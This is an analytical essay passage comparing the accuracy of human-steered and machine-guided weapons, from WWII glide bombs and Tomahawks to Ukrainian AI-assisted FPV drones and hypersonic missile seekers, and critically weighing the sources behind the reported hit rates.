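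Comparing TOW with the original Sagger won't settle the question either, because some of TOW's advantage comes from its speed rather than from who steers it. TOW's top speed is around 300 metres per second, against 115 for the Sagger, so it spends less time in the air. That gives the tank less time to hide and the enemy less time to shoot at the gunner.

Laser-guided bombs divide the work in a similar way. A person holds a laser spot on the target, and the bomb steers itself towards the reflected light. American aircraft dropped about 28,000 of these bombs in Vietnam, and nearly half were direct hits, even though a crewman often had to aim the laser out of the side window of a second aircraft.

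| Weapon | What the person does in flight | Testing or training | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz X and Hs 293 | Steers by joystick | 50% hits | About 11% of those with working guidance |
| AZON | Steers left or right | Half within about 22 feet of the line, from 15,000 feet | 14% hits in Burma |
| Sagger | Steers by joystick | 60–90% hits, by early estimates | 2–25% in poor conditions |
| Laser-guided bombs | Holds a laser on the target | – | Nearly 50% direct hits in Vietnam |

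The last row looks much better than the other three, but the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the steering. The Germans were attacking warships that moved and fired back, and they had the electronics of 1943, while many targets in Vietnam were fixed. The delay calculation does predict a difference in this direction, and I expect at least part of the gap would remain in a test with comparable targets and electronics.

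### Matching pictures with the ground

Nobody steers a Tomahawk at any stage, and near the target it relies on scene matching. Planners choose places that look distinctive from above and store a picture of each. A camera photographs the ground as the missile passes over one of these places. The computer shifts the new picture across the stored one in small steps and measures how well they match at each position. The shift that gives the best match shows how far the missile is from its estimated position, and the missile corrects its course. The American Pershing II ballistic missile used radar pictures in a similar way.

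Human reaction time and fear do not affect picture matching, but the method has its own weaknesses. The pictures may not match well if snow has fallen or bombs have flattened the buildings. Over featureless ground, the pictures fit about equally well in many different alignments. The terrain matching that the missile uses earlier in its flight has a similar problem over flat land.

The first large test in combat was the war against Iraq in 1991. The Department of Defense's *The Air Campaign Against Al Muthanna* counts 260 successful Tomahawk launches, 73% of them in the first three days and none after 1 February. It suggests the missiles were too expensive for their relatively small warheads. A successful launch means only that the missile took off properly, so we can't tell from this figure how many hit. The account also has no damage assessments for the attacks it discusses.

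*Cruise Missiles*, a 1995 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that Tomahawks hit their intended aim points at rates "approaching those of manned precision strike aircraft" such as the F-117A stealth fighter. The report drew on studies by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and on GAO's own analysis of survey data. The auditors also noted that the desert made the missile difficult to use and that missions took a long time to plan. Results improved in later raids on the Zafraniyah nuclear facility and the Iraqi intelligence headquarters.

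The Pentagon and industry had put the F-117A's hit rate at 80%, and "approaching" that would be an excellent result for a missile that nobody steers. But Aviation Week's *On Second Thought* reports that GAO's auditors reduced the figure to between 41% and 60%. If the true rate was 41%, a missile "approaching" it would miss more often than it hit. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that many postwar claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable", and named the Tomahawk among the weapons concerned.

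*GAO Launches a Dud*, an article in the Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, attacked the first public version of the auditors' study for creating the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons had done no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine had an obvious interest in defending the Air Force, and some of the dispute was about value for money, which has little bearing on where the weapons landed.

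Comparing the Tomahawk with the F-117A's laser-guided bombs is more useful than the adjectives either side uses, because people had different roles in guiding the two weapons. An F-117A pilot found the target on a screen and held a laser on it until the bomb hit, while no one did anything comparable for a Tomahawk. Both weapons steered themselves, but the bombs, which had a person watching the target, did slightly better in the same war and over the same country.

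I wouldn't put too much weight on that comparison. A pilot who couldn't see the target through cloud could take the bomb home, which didn't count as a miss, but a Tomahawk couldn't return. The two weapons also carried different warheads and were often used against different targets. Still, this is about as close as the historical record comes to testing full automation against a person who only aims, and it doesn't support the claim that removing the last person makes a weapon more accurate.

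### Choosing the exact spot

The best evidence for keeping someone involved comes from air-launched, television-guided weapons for which an aircrew member picks the final aim point from the camera picture. An early television-guided weapon, the American GB-4 glide bomb of 1944, had a CEP of 61 metres in tests. The bombardier could see where the bomb was going, but he had to steer it with a joystick while watching a poor picture.

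Later weapons had better cameras and did more of the flying automatically. In January 1991, crude oil was pouring into the Persian Gulf from a terminal off Kuwait, and the US Air Force wanted to cut the flow by destroying the onshore pipe manifolds that fed it, which were small targets inside a large installation. F-111 crews used television-guided GBU-15 bombs, and a crewman watching the camera picture guided them onto the manifolds. The strike shows what a person can contribute late in the flight, when the picture has enough detail to tell one piece of pipework from another. But one success can't establish a hit rate, and other weapons might also have worked.

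That contribution differs from the Sagger gunner's. Picking out the right manifold takes judgement and can tolerate a quarter-second delay, provided the weapon then holds the chosen point by itself, whereas keeping a missile on a line takes fast, even corrections throughout the flight, often while the launcher is under fire. Machines are better at making those corrections, and the record from the Fritz X to the laser-guided bomb supports this fairly well, even after allowing for faster missiles and better electronics.

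This evidence does not also support letting machines choose what to hit, because a person picked the target for every hit counted here, either on the spot or, for the Tomahawk, from photographs before launch. A person watching the missile's video feed can also break off the attack, but that is a separate matter from accuracy.

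## What do the drone hit rates from Ukraine show?

Ukraine's small attack drones come closer than any earlier weapon to providing the missing experiment, a comparison of the same weapon steered by a person and by a computer. Ukrainian units can buy first-person-view drones with or without a guidance module, and both kinds fly on the same front. People who have worked with the modules report very large gains. But the comparison is confounded, because a module changes both who steers at the end and whether the drone still needs its radio link.

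The most quoted figure comes from Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In March 2025 she wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones could often do what had previously taken eight or nine. Her "autonomous navigation" includes terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation. The trade press quickly repeated the claim, and Breaking Defense (2025) opened its article with the "three- or four-fold" improvement.

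### How CSIS arrived at 70–80%

Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. This makes the figures more reliable than a single company's claim, but nobody counted hits specifically for the study. CSIS doesn't say how many flights the percentages cover or which units carried them out.

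The interviewees may well have all heard the same number, which would also make their agreement weaker evidence. The figure was circulating as a forecast before anyone reported it as a result. Eight months earlier, Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024) quoted Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence start-ups, who predicted that AI-operated drones could reach hit rates of around 80%.

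The figures are not quite consistent with each other either. Going from 10–20% to 70–80% multiplies the hit rate by between 3.5 and 8, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares, but CSIS summarises the gain as three- to fourfold. A gain of that size ending at 70–80% has to start from about 20%. The drone counts imply a lower baseline. If each drone hits with probability p, an attacker needs on average 1/p drones for the first hit, so eight or nine drones correspond to a hit rate of 11–12.5%.

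Automatic terminal guidance offers a smaller improvement over skilled pilots than over typical ones. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled operators typically reach 30–50%. The 70–80% reported for automatic guidance is 1.4 to 2.7 times the skilled operators' rate. Part of the headline gain therefore reflects the lower skill of the pilots used for comparison. That gain is still valuable to an army short of trained people, since soldiers can learn the automatic mode in a day or less.

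Bondar adds a caveat, which the press mostly omitted, that the precision of these strikes is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces accept an impact within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit a tank or trench, though not necessarily at its weakest point. One manufacturer in her report claims a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. If that means a CEP of 0.9 metres, which is only a guess, Washburn's formula gives an 85% chance of landing within 1.5 metres of the aim point and a 19% chance of landing within half a metre. The same drone could therefore have a high or low hit rate depending on whether the pilot wanted to hit the vehicle or one particular hatch.

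### Figures from sellers, and from everyone else

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a small camera and computer that units can add to an ordinary first-person-view drone for roughly $70. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent (*AI drones in Ukraine*) that preliminary results from one brigade showed the share of drones hitting their targets rising from 20% to 80%. In September 2025 he said the product had made strikes two to four times as effective, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*. The brigade's fourfold increase is at the top of that range, and a doubling from the same 20% would give only 40%.

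The American company Shield AI makes a higher-end product called Hivemind. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reported in June 2026 that, according to the company's president, Ryan Tseng, munitions using the software hit their targets at least 75% of the time "in real conflicts". To tell how much the software added, we would also need to know how often the same munitions hit without it.

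These companies may be reporting honestly but still mislead readers, because a seller chooses which brigade to talk about. Bondar herself told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones is marketing.

Several estimates for ordinary piloted drones come from people with nothing to sell. Makarchuk told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. Brave1 promotes drone technology, so he was hardly neutral about its future, but he had no obvious reason to overstate the pilots' accuracy. Robert Brovdi, who commanded a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave 20–40% for both armies in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, counting only recorded hits on the target. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) puts the usual range at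 20–50% and warns that the data are fragmentary. CSIS's starting point of 10–20% is low compared with these estimates.

There is much less independent evidence on the machine-guided drones, and some of it is discouraging. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front and had trouble following moving targets. He was criticizing a technology he was trying to build, in May 2025, two months after CSIS published its 70–80% figure.

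Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of these systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. People in the industry told them that the software often still needed work and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions. No independent count of machine-guided strikes appears to be public, so every hit rate in the seventies or eighties comes from a seller or from interviews in which sellers took part.

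### What the software takes over

The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy in the usual way, using its camera picture to look for a target. When the pilot finds one, they mark it on the screen and flip a switch. The software then tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it from hundreds of metres away, or sometimes farther. With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path while the link lasts. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the object the pilot chose.

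A person picks the target and the machine tracks it, much as a camera's autofocus tracks a face. The machine can lose the target in shadow or under trees, or drift onto something else, as when a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

The handover comes at the point where a radio link is least reliable. Jammers on vehicles and in trenches mostly protect the few hundred metres around them. Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who flew with a Ukrainian drone team, describes how operators climb, point the drone at the target and hope it keeps going in the right direction after they lose the picture. This often fails against a doorway or a window.

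Some modules also help earlier in the flight. VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, after which the pilot can resume control. According to CSIS, this feature alone makes success much more likely. Cruise mode doesn't steer the drone onto a target, but every drone it saves still counts towards the "AI drone" hit rate.

CSIS also lists steering problems unrelated to jamming, including signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a truck driving at 10 metres per second would move 20 to 30 metres from where the pilot saw it. Such delays can't be normal, since pilots do hit moving vehicles while steering manually, but on a bad link they would make machine steering nearly essential.

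### Separating the link from the steering

A simple invented case shows how much the link can distort the comparison. Suppose the radio link survives to the end in 30% of flights, and the pilot then hits in 70% of those:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

The pilot's hit rate is 21%. A machine that needs no link and hits in 75% of all flights has a hit rate 3.6 times as high (0.75 ÷ 0.21), although it steers only about 7% better (0.75 ÷ 0.70). The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from no longer losing seven drones in ten before anyone can finish steering them.

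The 30% and 70% figures are assumptions, but Jajcay's statistics allow an attempt at the same split with real flights. He served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a team using radio-controlled drones in the Donbas and recorded why sorties failed.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
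| Lost to jamming by Ukrainian forces | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | at least 3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | about 10% |

Jamming and interference together account for about 37% of sorties. The team's successes, 43% of all sorties, came from the other 63%, so about 68% of sorties with a working link succeeded (43 ÷ 63). That is close to the 70% in the invented example. If the lost drones would otherwise have done as well as the others, a link that nobody could disturb would have raised the team's success rate from 43% to 68% without any change in who steered.

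Better steering would have helped this team much less than a better link. The last row of the table is the only one that contains pilots' misses, and it also includes dead batteries and signals lost behind buildings. If perfect steering had turned all of these failures into hits, and the same share of warheads had failed to explode as before, the rate would have risen from 43% to about 51%. By this rough estimate, a better link would have added about 25 percentage points and better steering at most 8.

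These are approximate numbers from one team, and its categories may overlap. Jammed targets may also have been better defended, in which case some of the lost drones would have missed anyway. But the difference is large enough that the result would hold despite a fair amount of error.

A guidance module could not have delivered all 25 points, because software can lock on only after the pilot has found the target. A drone that loses its link before then has nothing to lock on to. The Institute for the Study of War relays two public statements by Ukrainian manufacturers about this problem. In the summer of 2024, the head of a drone company said that Russian jammers along the front line, rather than next to the targets, made it hard to stay connected to the drones after launch. In May 2025, the manufacturer who called the technology "raw" said that Ukrainian forces struggled to get quadcopters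 with the software within range of a target. A cruise mode solves part of the problem if the drone regains its link after passing through the jamming.

Warhead failures also limit the success rate possible under Jajcay's definition. About one in five of the drones that struck their target didn't explode, so even if every sortie had ended in a strike, only 81% would have counted as successes. Reaching 80% by his standard would require almost perfect flying and a link that almost never failed, or better warheads. The Fourth Law's 80% is easier to believe if it counts every drone that reached its target, whether or not it exploded.

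### Keeping the pilot and replacing the radio

Another way to defeat jamming is to replace the radio with a glass fibre, which the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. Wire-guided missiles have worked like this for decades. The pilot steers until impact and, the Kyiv Independent notes, gets a clear picture right up to the target. Because fibre-optic drones resist jamming but still have a human pilot, they offer a test of how much each affects the hit rate.

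The best comparison comes from a single unit. In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the commander of the Azov brigade's drone battalion, call sign Yas, said that a fibre-optic drone has a 50% or higher chance of reaching its target, while a radio drone's chance can fall to 30%. That is a gain of about 1.7 times, with people steering both kinds. Moving from Jajcay's 43% to 68% would be a gain of 1.6. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the definitions differ, but both comparisons point to a large improvement from the link alone.

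In Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone manufacturer Vyriy, says that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones reach their targets 10–30% of the time at distances of up to 15 kilometres, and up to 50% of the time with a 10-kilometre spool. He puts the rate for Russian drones at 80% at up to 20 kilometres. He attributes the difference to the Russian drones' better electronics and sturdier fibre, and thinks pilot error causes most of their remaining failures.

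If the Russian figure of 80% is right, human pilots with a good link match the highest hit rates claimed for machine guidance. The figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from intercepted Russian radio messages, whose senders may have been boasting to each other, and Babenko was using it to criticise rival Ukrainian manufacturers. But his company also sells drones with The Fourth Law's module, so he had little to gain by crediting hand-steered drones with such a high rate.

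Fibre doesn't give a pilot a perfect link, as the low Ukrainian figures show. It snags on obstacles and can break if it is badly wound or the drone doubles back. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), soldiers describe whole deliveries that turned out to be defective. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, which makes the drone harder to balance, and several pilots Jajcay met refused to use fibre-optic drones. A 20% hit rate for these drones probably reflects bad spools rather than bad pilots, so it is weak evidence of how well people steer.

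| Figure from | Link and steering at the end | Rate | What it counts | Sells drones or guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS interviews | Radio, pilot | 10–20% | "Target engagement success" | Some interviewees |
| CSIS interviews | Software | 70–80% | The same | Some interviewees |
| Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law | Software | 80%, up from 20% | Hits, one brigade | Yes |
| Tseng, Shield AI | Software | 75% or more | Strikes on targets | Yes |
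| Makarchuk, Brave1 | Radio, pilot | 30–50%, new pilots 10% | Hits | No, but promotes them |
| Brovdi | Radio, pilot | 20–40% | Recorded strikes | No |
| Jajcay | Radio, pilot | 43% | Hits that exploded | No |
| Yas, Azov | Radio, pilot | As low as 30% | Reaching the target | No |
| Yas, Azov | Fibre, pilot | 50% or more | Reaching the target | No |
| Babenko, on Ukrainian drones | Fibre, pilot | 10–50% | Reaching the target | Yes |
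| Babenko, on Russian drones | Fibre, pilot | 80% | Reaching the target | Yes |

The source of the gain matters for the claim that machines guide weapons more accurately than people do, and most of the drone evidence doesn't address that claim. The source may not matter to a commander, for whom a $70 module that doubles the number of hits is a bargain. Unlike fibre, software adds almost no weight and doesn't trail a cable through the trees. Fibre was also still scarce on the Ukrainian side in January 2026, when fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of the drones on the front, according to an officer quoted by Ukrainska Pravda.

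### Steering a drone from a thousand kilometres away

Long-range drones should provide a second test. Russia's Shahed-type drones normally fly to coordinates entered before launch, but Russia has reportedly given some of them cameras and radio links so that an operator can steer them at the end. This change adds a person to the terminal phase, whereas the usual change removes one. A clear rise in accuracy would be good evidence for keeping people involved.

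No public hit rate seems to cover these drones separately. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 999 hits from 7,974 drones between 1 March and 12 May 2025, or 12.5%. Its *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 886 hits from 5,131 drones in December, or 17.3%. The new cameras could explain the increase, but so could other factors. Yasir Atalan, an analyst at CSIS, attributed an earlier rise in 2025 to larger attacks, swarming and higher flight, in Financial Times comments relayed by Euromaidan Press' *FT*.

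Even a large effect would be hard to see in the totals if few drones had the equipment. Suppose operators steered one drone in ten, and this doubled those drones' chance of hitting from 12.5% to 25%. The overall rate would rise only to 13.75%, well within the month-to-month variation.

Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone is another hand-steered case. It flies parts of its route by itself, but according to CSIS an operator mainly steers the final approach manually, even against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. The Lyutyi is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. That figure is not a hit rate, and it could simply mean that Ukraine launched more Lyutyis than anything else. It does show that an air force can run a successful campaign of this kind with a person steering the final approach.

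Air defences probably determine most of these rates, and better terminal guidance helps only the drones that survive long enough to use it. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a study by the London think tank RUSI, which found that about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets even when they have overwhelmed or broken through Russian defences. Rates also change as defenders learn. The success rate of the FP-1, a drone that took Russia by surprise in late 2024, went through a "long and steep decline" before showing signs of recovery in 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*.

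### What a fair trial would look like

None of the before-and-after claims has a proper control group. The brigade that used The Fourth Law's modules may also have received better drones, more training or a quieter sector. Installing a module can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which helps the pilot as well as the software. If Russian jamming changed between the two periods, the comparison would partly measure that change.

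Pilots also choose when to use the equipment. They might save it for heavily jammed targets, which would make it look worse than it is, or for tanks and artillery, where it works best. The choice of missions also affects the piloted figures. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and a disabled vehicle can't dodge. His team also declined missions that it knew would fail because of the weather, technical faults or interference. Counting those as failures lowers his six-month success rate from 43% to 20–30%, which implies that the team turned down between 30% and just over half of all requests.

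A drone can also hit a target without disabling it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* cites data shared by special operators in which it took 10 to 15 drones on average to disable a heavily protected armoured vehicle. Many of those drones may have hit. So "eight or nine drones per target" could reflect armour and small warheads as much as misses. If so, software that hits more often but can't choose a weak spot would save fewer drones than its hit rate suggests.

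A better trial wouldn't be hard to design. A brigade could fit every drone in a batch with the same module, randomly choose the flights on which the pilot may switch it on, and record every launch. A few dozen flights would be enough to tell a 20% hit rate from an 80% one. Testing whether the module also steers better than a pilot with a working link would take far more. To distinguish 70% from 75% with the usual statistical safeguards, the brigade would need about 1,250 flights in each group on which the link survived. Ukraine uses enough drones to do this, but a unit under attack has more urgent priorities than randomizing how it fights.

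### How far the drones can stand in for missiles

In the invented example, the link accounts for a factor of 3.3 and the steering for a factor of 1.07. Neither factor applies to a Tomahawk, because nobody steers it. The drone results apply best to weapons that a person steers by radio or through a camera against similar targets at similar distances, such as some anti-tank missiles and television-guided bombs. Most of the gain would disappear for wire-guided missiles, because jammers can't block their link.

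Higher speed, by contrast, should make the steering factor larger, because it leaves a pilot less time to correct mistakes. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, which is long enough for a pilot to notice a mistake and correct it several times. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers the same distance in 2 seconds. Hit rates for slow drones can't show how much larger the factor would be for faster weapons.

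Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses to chase Shaheds, would be more informative. The target moves fast and increasingly takes evasive action, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software should handle this far better than an operator who sees a delayed picture and can't feel the wind. Azhnyuk said in the same article that most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on a pilot, while the American-made Merops already used AI. A count of hits by each type against the same kind of Shahed would be better evidence about steering than anything published so far.

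## Can a hypersonic missile home on a target, and could a human help it?

At 1,700 metres per second, five times the speed of sound at sea level, a missile covers 500 metres, the length of a drone's final approach, in 0.3 seconds. If a gunner took a quarter of a second to react, the missile would fly 425 metres before his hand moved. The last 10 kilometres take about 6 seconds. These times rule out steering by hand, so hypersonic missiles, like cruise missiles, have no hand-steered version for comparison. It is still uncertain whether a machine can find and hit a target at this speed, and whether a person could usefully do anything other than steer.

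### Heat, charged gas and the price of slowing down

A seeker needs a window to look through. On a radar seeker this is the radome, a nose cone that lets radio waves pass. At hypersonic speed, air comes almost to a stop against the nose, and its temperature rises by roughly:

temperature rise in °C ≈ V² ÷ 2,000

where V is the missile's speed in metres per second. At 1,700 metres per second the rise is about 1,450°C. At 2,500 the formula gives more than 3,000°C, which is somewhat too high, because at such temperatures part of the energy goes into breaking up air molecules. The missile's skin radiates heat away and stays cooler than the air next to it, but it still gets very hot.

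The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, a 2023 comparison of these missiles with cheaper weapons, calls managing this heat the fundamental remaining challenge. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, quotes the office on "sustained temperatures as high as 3,000° Fahrenheit", or about 1,650°C. The office thought engineers would need extensive flight testing to learn how to shield the electronics and how materials behave under these conditions.

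Even if a sensor's window survives the heat, it can still interfere with the measurement. A hot radome may bend the radar beam, so that the target appears slightly to one side of its true position. An infrared sensor's window and the air in front of it glow in the infrared when hot, which can drown out a faint target.

Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, treat the radome as an unsolved problem. It has to be transparent to radar and withstand the temperature and pressure of hypersonic flight at low altitude. They add that the heat may ionise the air next to the vehicle and interfere with the radar. The three University of Arizona engineers favour autonomous hypersonic strikes, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

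The plasma sheath is ionised air, so hot that its molecules lose electrons, and these free electrons reflect or absorb radio waves. A low-density sheath stops only the lower frequencies, while a denser one stops higher frequencies too. Seeker radars generally use higher frequencies than navigation satellites, so a missile can lose its satellite signal while its radar still works. The sheath also fades as the missile slows down, and little of it should remain at Mach 5 near the ground. It therefore threatens satellite navigation and data links during the long glide, the gap that the 2021 navigation paper addresses, more than it threatens a seeker in the last few seconds.

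Slowing down would help with most of this. Halving the speed from 1,700 to 850 metres per second reduces the temperature rise from about 1,450°C to 360°C. It also lets the missile turn more tightly. At 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, the missile's turning radius falls from 59 kilometres to 15.

But a missile that slows to half its speed is no longer hypersonic. It takes 12 seconds instead of 6 to cover the last 10 kilometres, which gives the defenders twice as long to shoot at it, and it arrives with a quarter of the energy. An attacker who chose speed to get past air defences would lose it where those defences are often strongest. If the missile stays fast, the pressure on its nose and fins rises about thirtyfold as it dives from 25 kilometres to sea level, because the air becomes that much denser.

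### Fixed targets and moving ones

American designers seem to have started with fixed targets, which a missile can hit with only good navigation and the right coordinates. In *Autonomous Hypersonics*, a 2018 article about work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Lacy reports that the hypersonic vehicles of the time relied "solely on GPS for their terminal accuracy".

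A missile needs more than launch-time coordinates to hit a moving ship. The Congressional Budget Office gives flight times of roughly 15 to 30 minutes for hypersonic strikes from thousands of kilometres away. A ship doing 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, covers 14 to 28 kilometres in that time. Even a 6-second-old position would be wrong by about 90 metres, more than the width of any warship. The missile needs its own seeker, or a working link that supplies a stream of fresh positions from an aircraft or satellite able to track the ship.

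Once the missile has found the ship, following it is comparatively easy. The distance a missile can move sideways is about ½ × a × t², where a is its sideways acceleration and t is the time left. At 5 g, it can shift its impact point by about 880 metres in 6 seconds, while the ship can move only 90 metres. With 1 second left, the missile can shift its impact point by only 25 metres. If the seeker finds the ship that late and the missile is 100 metres off course, no guidance software can prevent a miss. The seeker therefore has to find the right object early, through a hot window, which is probably harder than steering.

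How much accuracy an attacker needs depends on the warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) quotes the physicist James Acton, who told a congressional commission that a nuclear-armed glider would still be effective "if it were 10 or even 100 times less accurate" than a conventional one. Chen reported an improvement in the same range in 2021. A country that arms its gliders with nuclear warheads could do without such a gain, but the United States plans only conventional gliders and so needs as much accuracy as possible.

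According to the Congressional Research Service, Mike White, formerly the Pentagon's principal director for hypersonics, said that hypersonic cruise missiles, which have engines, could be fitted with seekers more easily than gliders. A claim that "hypersonic missiles" can home on ships may therefore be true of one kind but not the other.

### A hit rate of 100%, in simulation

Gaudet and Furfaro (2021) addressed the steering part of the problem in *Terminal Adaptive Guidance for Autonomous Hypersonic Strike Weapons via Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program earns rewards for good results, to train a neural network to guide an unpowered hypersonic missile through its final dive. The targets moved at up to 30 metres per second, and in some flights the missile had to switch to a new target on the way down. A flight counted as a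 success if the missile passed within 5 metres of the target's centre while still travelling at 1,700 metres per second or more.

| Conditions | Flight model | Average miss | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Simplified | 1.4 m | 100% |
| Air density and aerodynamic forces off by up to 20% | Simplified | 1.7 m | 98.1% |
| As in training | Fuller | 5.4 m | 65.9% |
| As in training, but no change of target | Fuller | 1.6 m | 99.7% |

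In other tests with the simplified model, which included partly failed controls and a vehicle of the wrong weight, the success rate stayed between 98.9% and 99.9%. One row of the results has 99.9% of flights within 5 metres but only 99.5% within 10, which is impossible, so the decimals are not very reliable.

The average miss of 1.4 metres is about the smallest the simulation could show, so it isn't really a measurement of accuracy either. A simulation moves the missile forward in small time steps, which limit how finely it can measure a miss. Gaudet and Furfaro put the best average their simulation could show at 1.7 metres for a missile arriving at 2,500 metres per second. Their missiles arrived at about 2,180 metres per second on average, which would make the limit about 1.5 metres.

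The third row is more informative. The simplified model treats the missile as a point that changes direction on command, while in the fuller model it also has to rotate its body by moving its control surfaces, as a real vehicle does. Under the same mission conditions, the success rate was 100% in the simplified model and 65.9% in the fuller one. There was almost no gap without changes of target. Gaudet and Furfaro call these results preliminary and suspect that the aerodynamic data for their model vehicle covered too few flight conditions, so the gap may have closed since.

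A minority of flights also missed by a wide margin, which an average does not show. If the impacts in the third row had followed the circular pattern behind Washburn's formula, a weapon that landed within 5 metres 65.9% of the time should have landed within 10 metres 98.6% of the time. The actual figure was 83.7%.

Both flight models assume a radar seeker that can already identify and track the target at 200 kilometres. Gaudet and Furfaro added errors to the seeker's readings, partly to represent distortion by the radome, but the simulated seeker never lost its target in the clutter or followed the wrong one. By 2023 Gaudet and his colleagues were assuming that a seeker could reliably tell targets apart only within 30 kilometres, because a radar on such a weapon would probably have little power. The earlier assumption of 200 kilometres looks very optimistic, because the strength of a radar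 echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, making the echo from the same target about 2,000 times weaker at 200 kilometres than at 30.

The later paper also weakens the case that accuracy requires a learned guidance policy. Gaudet and colleagues used proportional navigation and found that it missed by less than 5 metres as long as the missile started within 20 degrees of the right heading. The comparison isn't quite fair to the neural network, which had to keep the vehicle within limits on heat, pressure and structural load that the 2023 simulation did not enforce. But once a seeker supplies good measurements, both kinds of software come within 5 metres, and Gaudet and Furfaro describe their network's behaviour as a form of proportional navigation. Learning may add the ability to get there without overheating the missile, even when the vehicle doesn't behave as its designers predicted.

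In the 2023 paper, the learned program instead decided which missile in a group should attack which target, about a thousand times faster than a conventional method and with nearly the same results. Gaudet and colleagues argue for full autonomy because the attacker may have little current information on where mobile forces are, in which case the missile would have to choose a target for itself within seconds. They don't claim that a person would make the missile less accurate. They simply assumed that the sensor would misjudge a target's value 10% of the time.

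### Eighty seconds or twelve

The seeker's range also determines whether a person can help, because it limits the time they have to act. A missile flying at 2,500 metres per second takes 80 seconds to cover 200 kilometres and 12 seconds to cover 30. The average flight in the 2021 simulation lasted 71 seconds, and Gaudet and colleagues put the phase in which the missile can detect its targets at 8 to 16 seconds.

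If a person needs 20 seconds to study the seeker's data and decide, and sending the data out and the command back takes another 2, the missile covers 55 kilometres in that time. If the person rejects the target, the missile needs a little over 6 seconds at 5 g to shift its impact point by 1 kilometre, and it travels another 16 kilometres while doing so. The data must therefore reach the person when the missile is at least 71 kilometres from the target. A seeker range of 200 kilometres leaves ample margin for this, but a range of 30 kilometres is too short.

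These figures are invented, and a well-prepared operator might decide in 5 seconds. Even then the total is about 34 kilometres, slightly more than the shorter range. With a realistic seeker, a person could confirm or cancel only by using another source, such as a drone or satellite watching the target, and would usually have to do so before the missile detected anything.

A longer seeker range would not necessarily give the operator a useful picture either. At 200 kilometres, a radar beam one degree wide covers 3.5 kilometres, enough to contain several ships. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the flight path, can produce a much sharper image, but Gaudet and colleagues think it might be too slow for this use. The operator might see just a few blips. Outside information, such as news that the ship has surrendered or that the coordinates were wrong, would probably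 be a better reason to cancel than anything on the screen.

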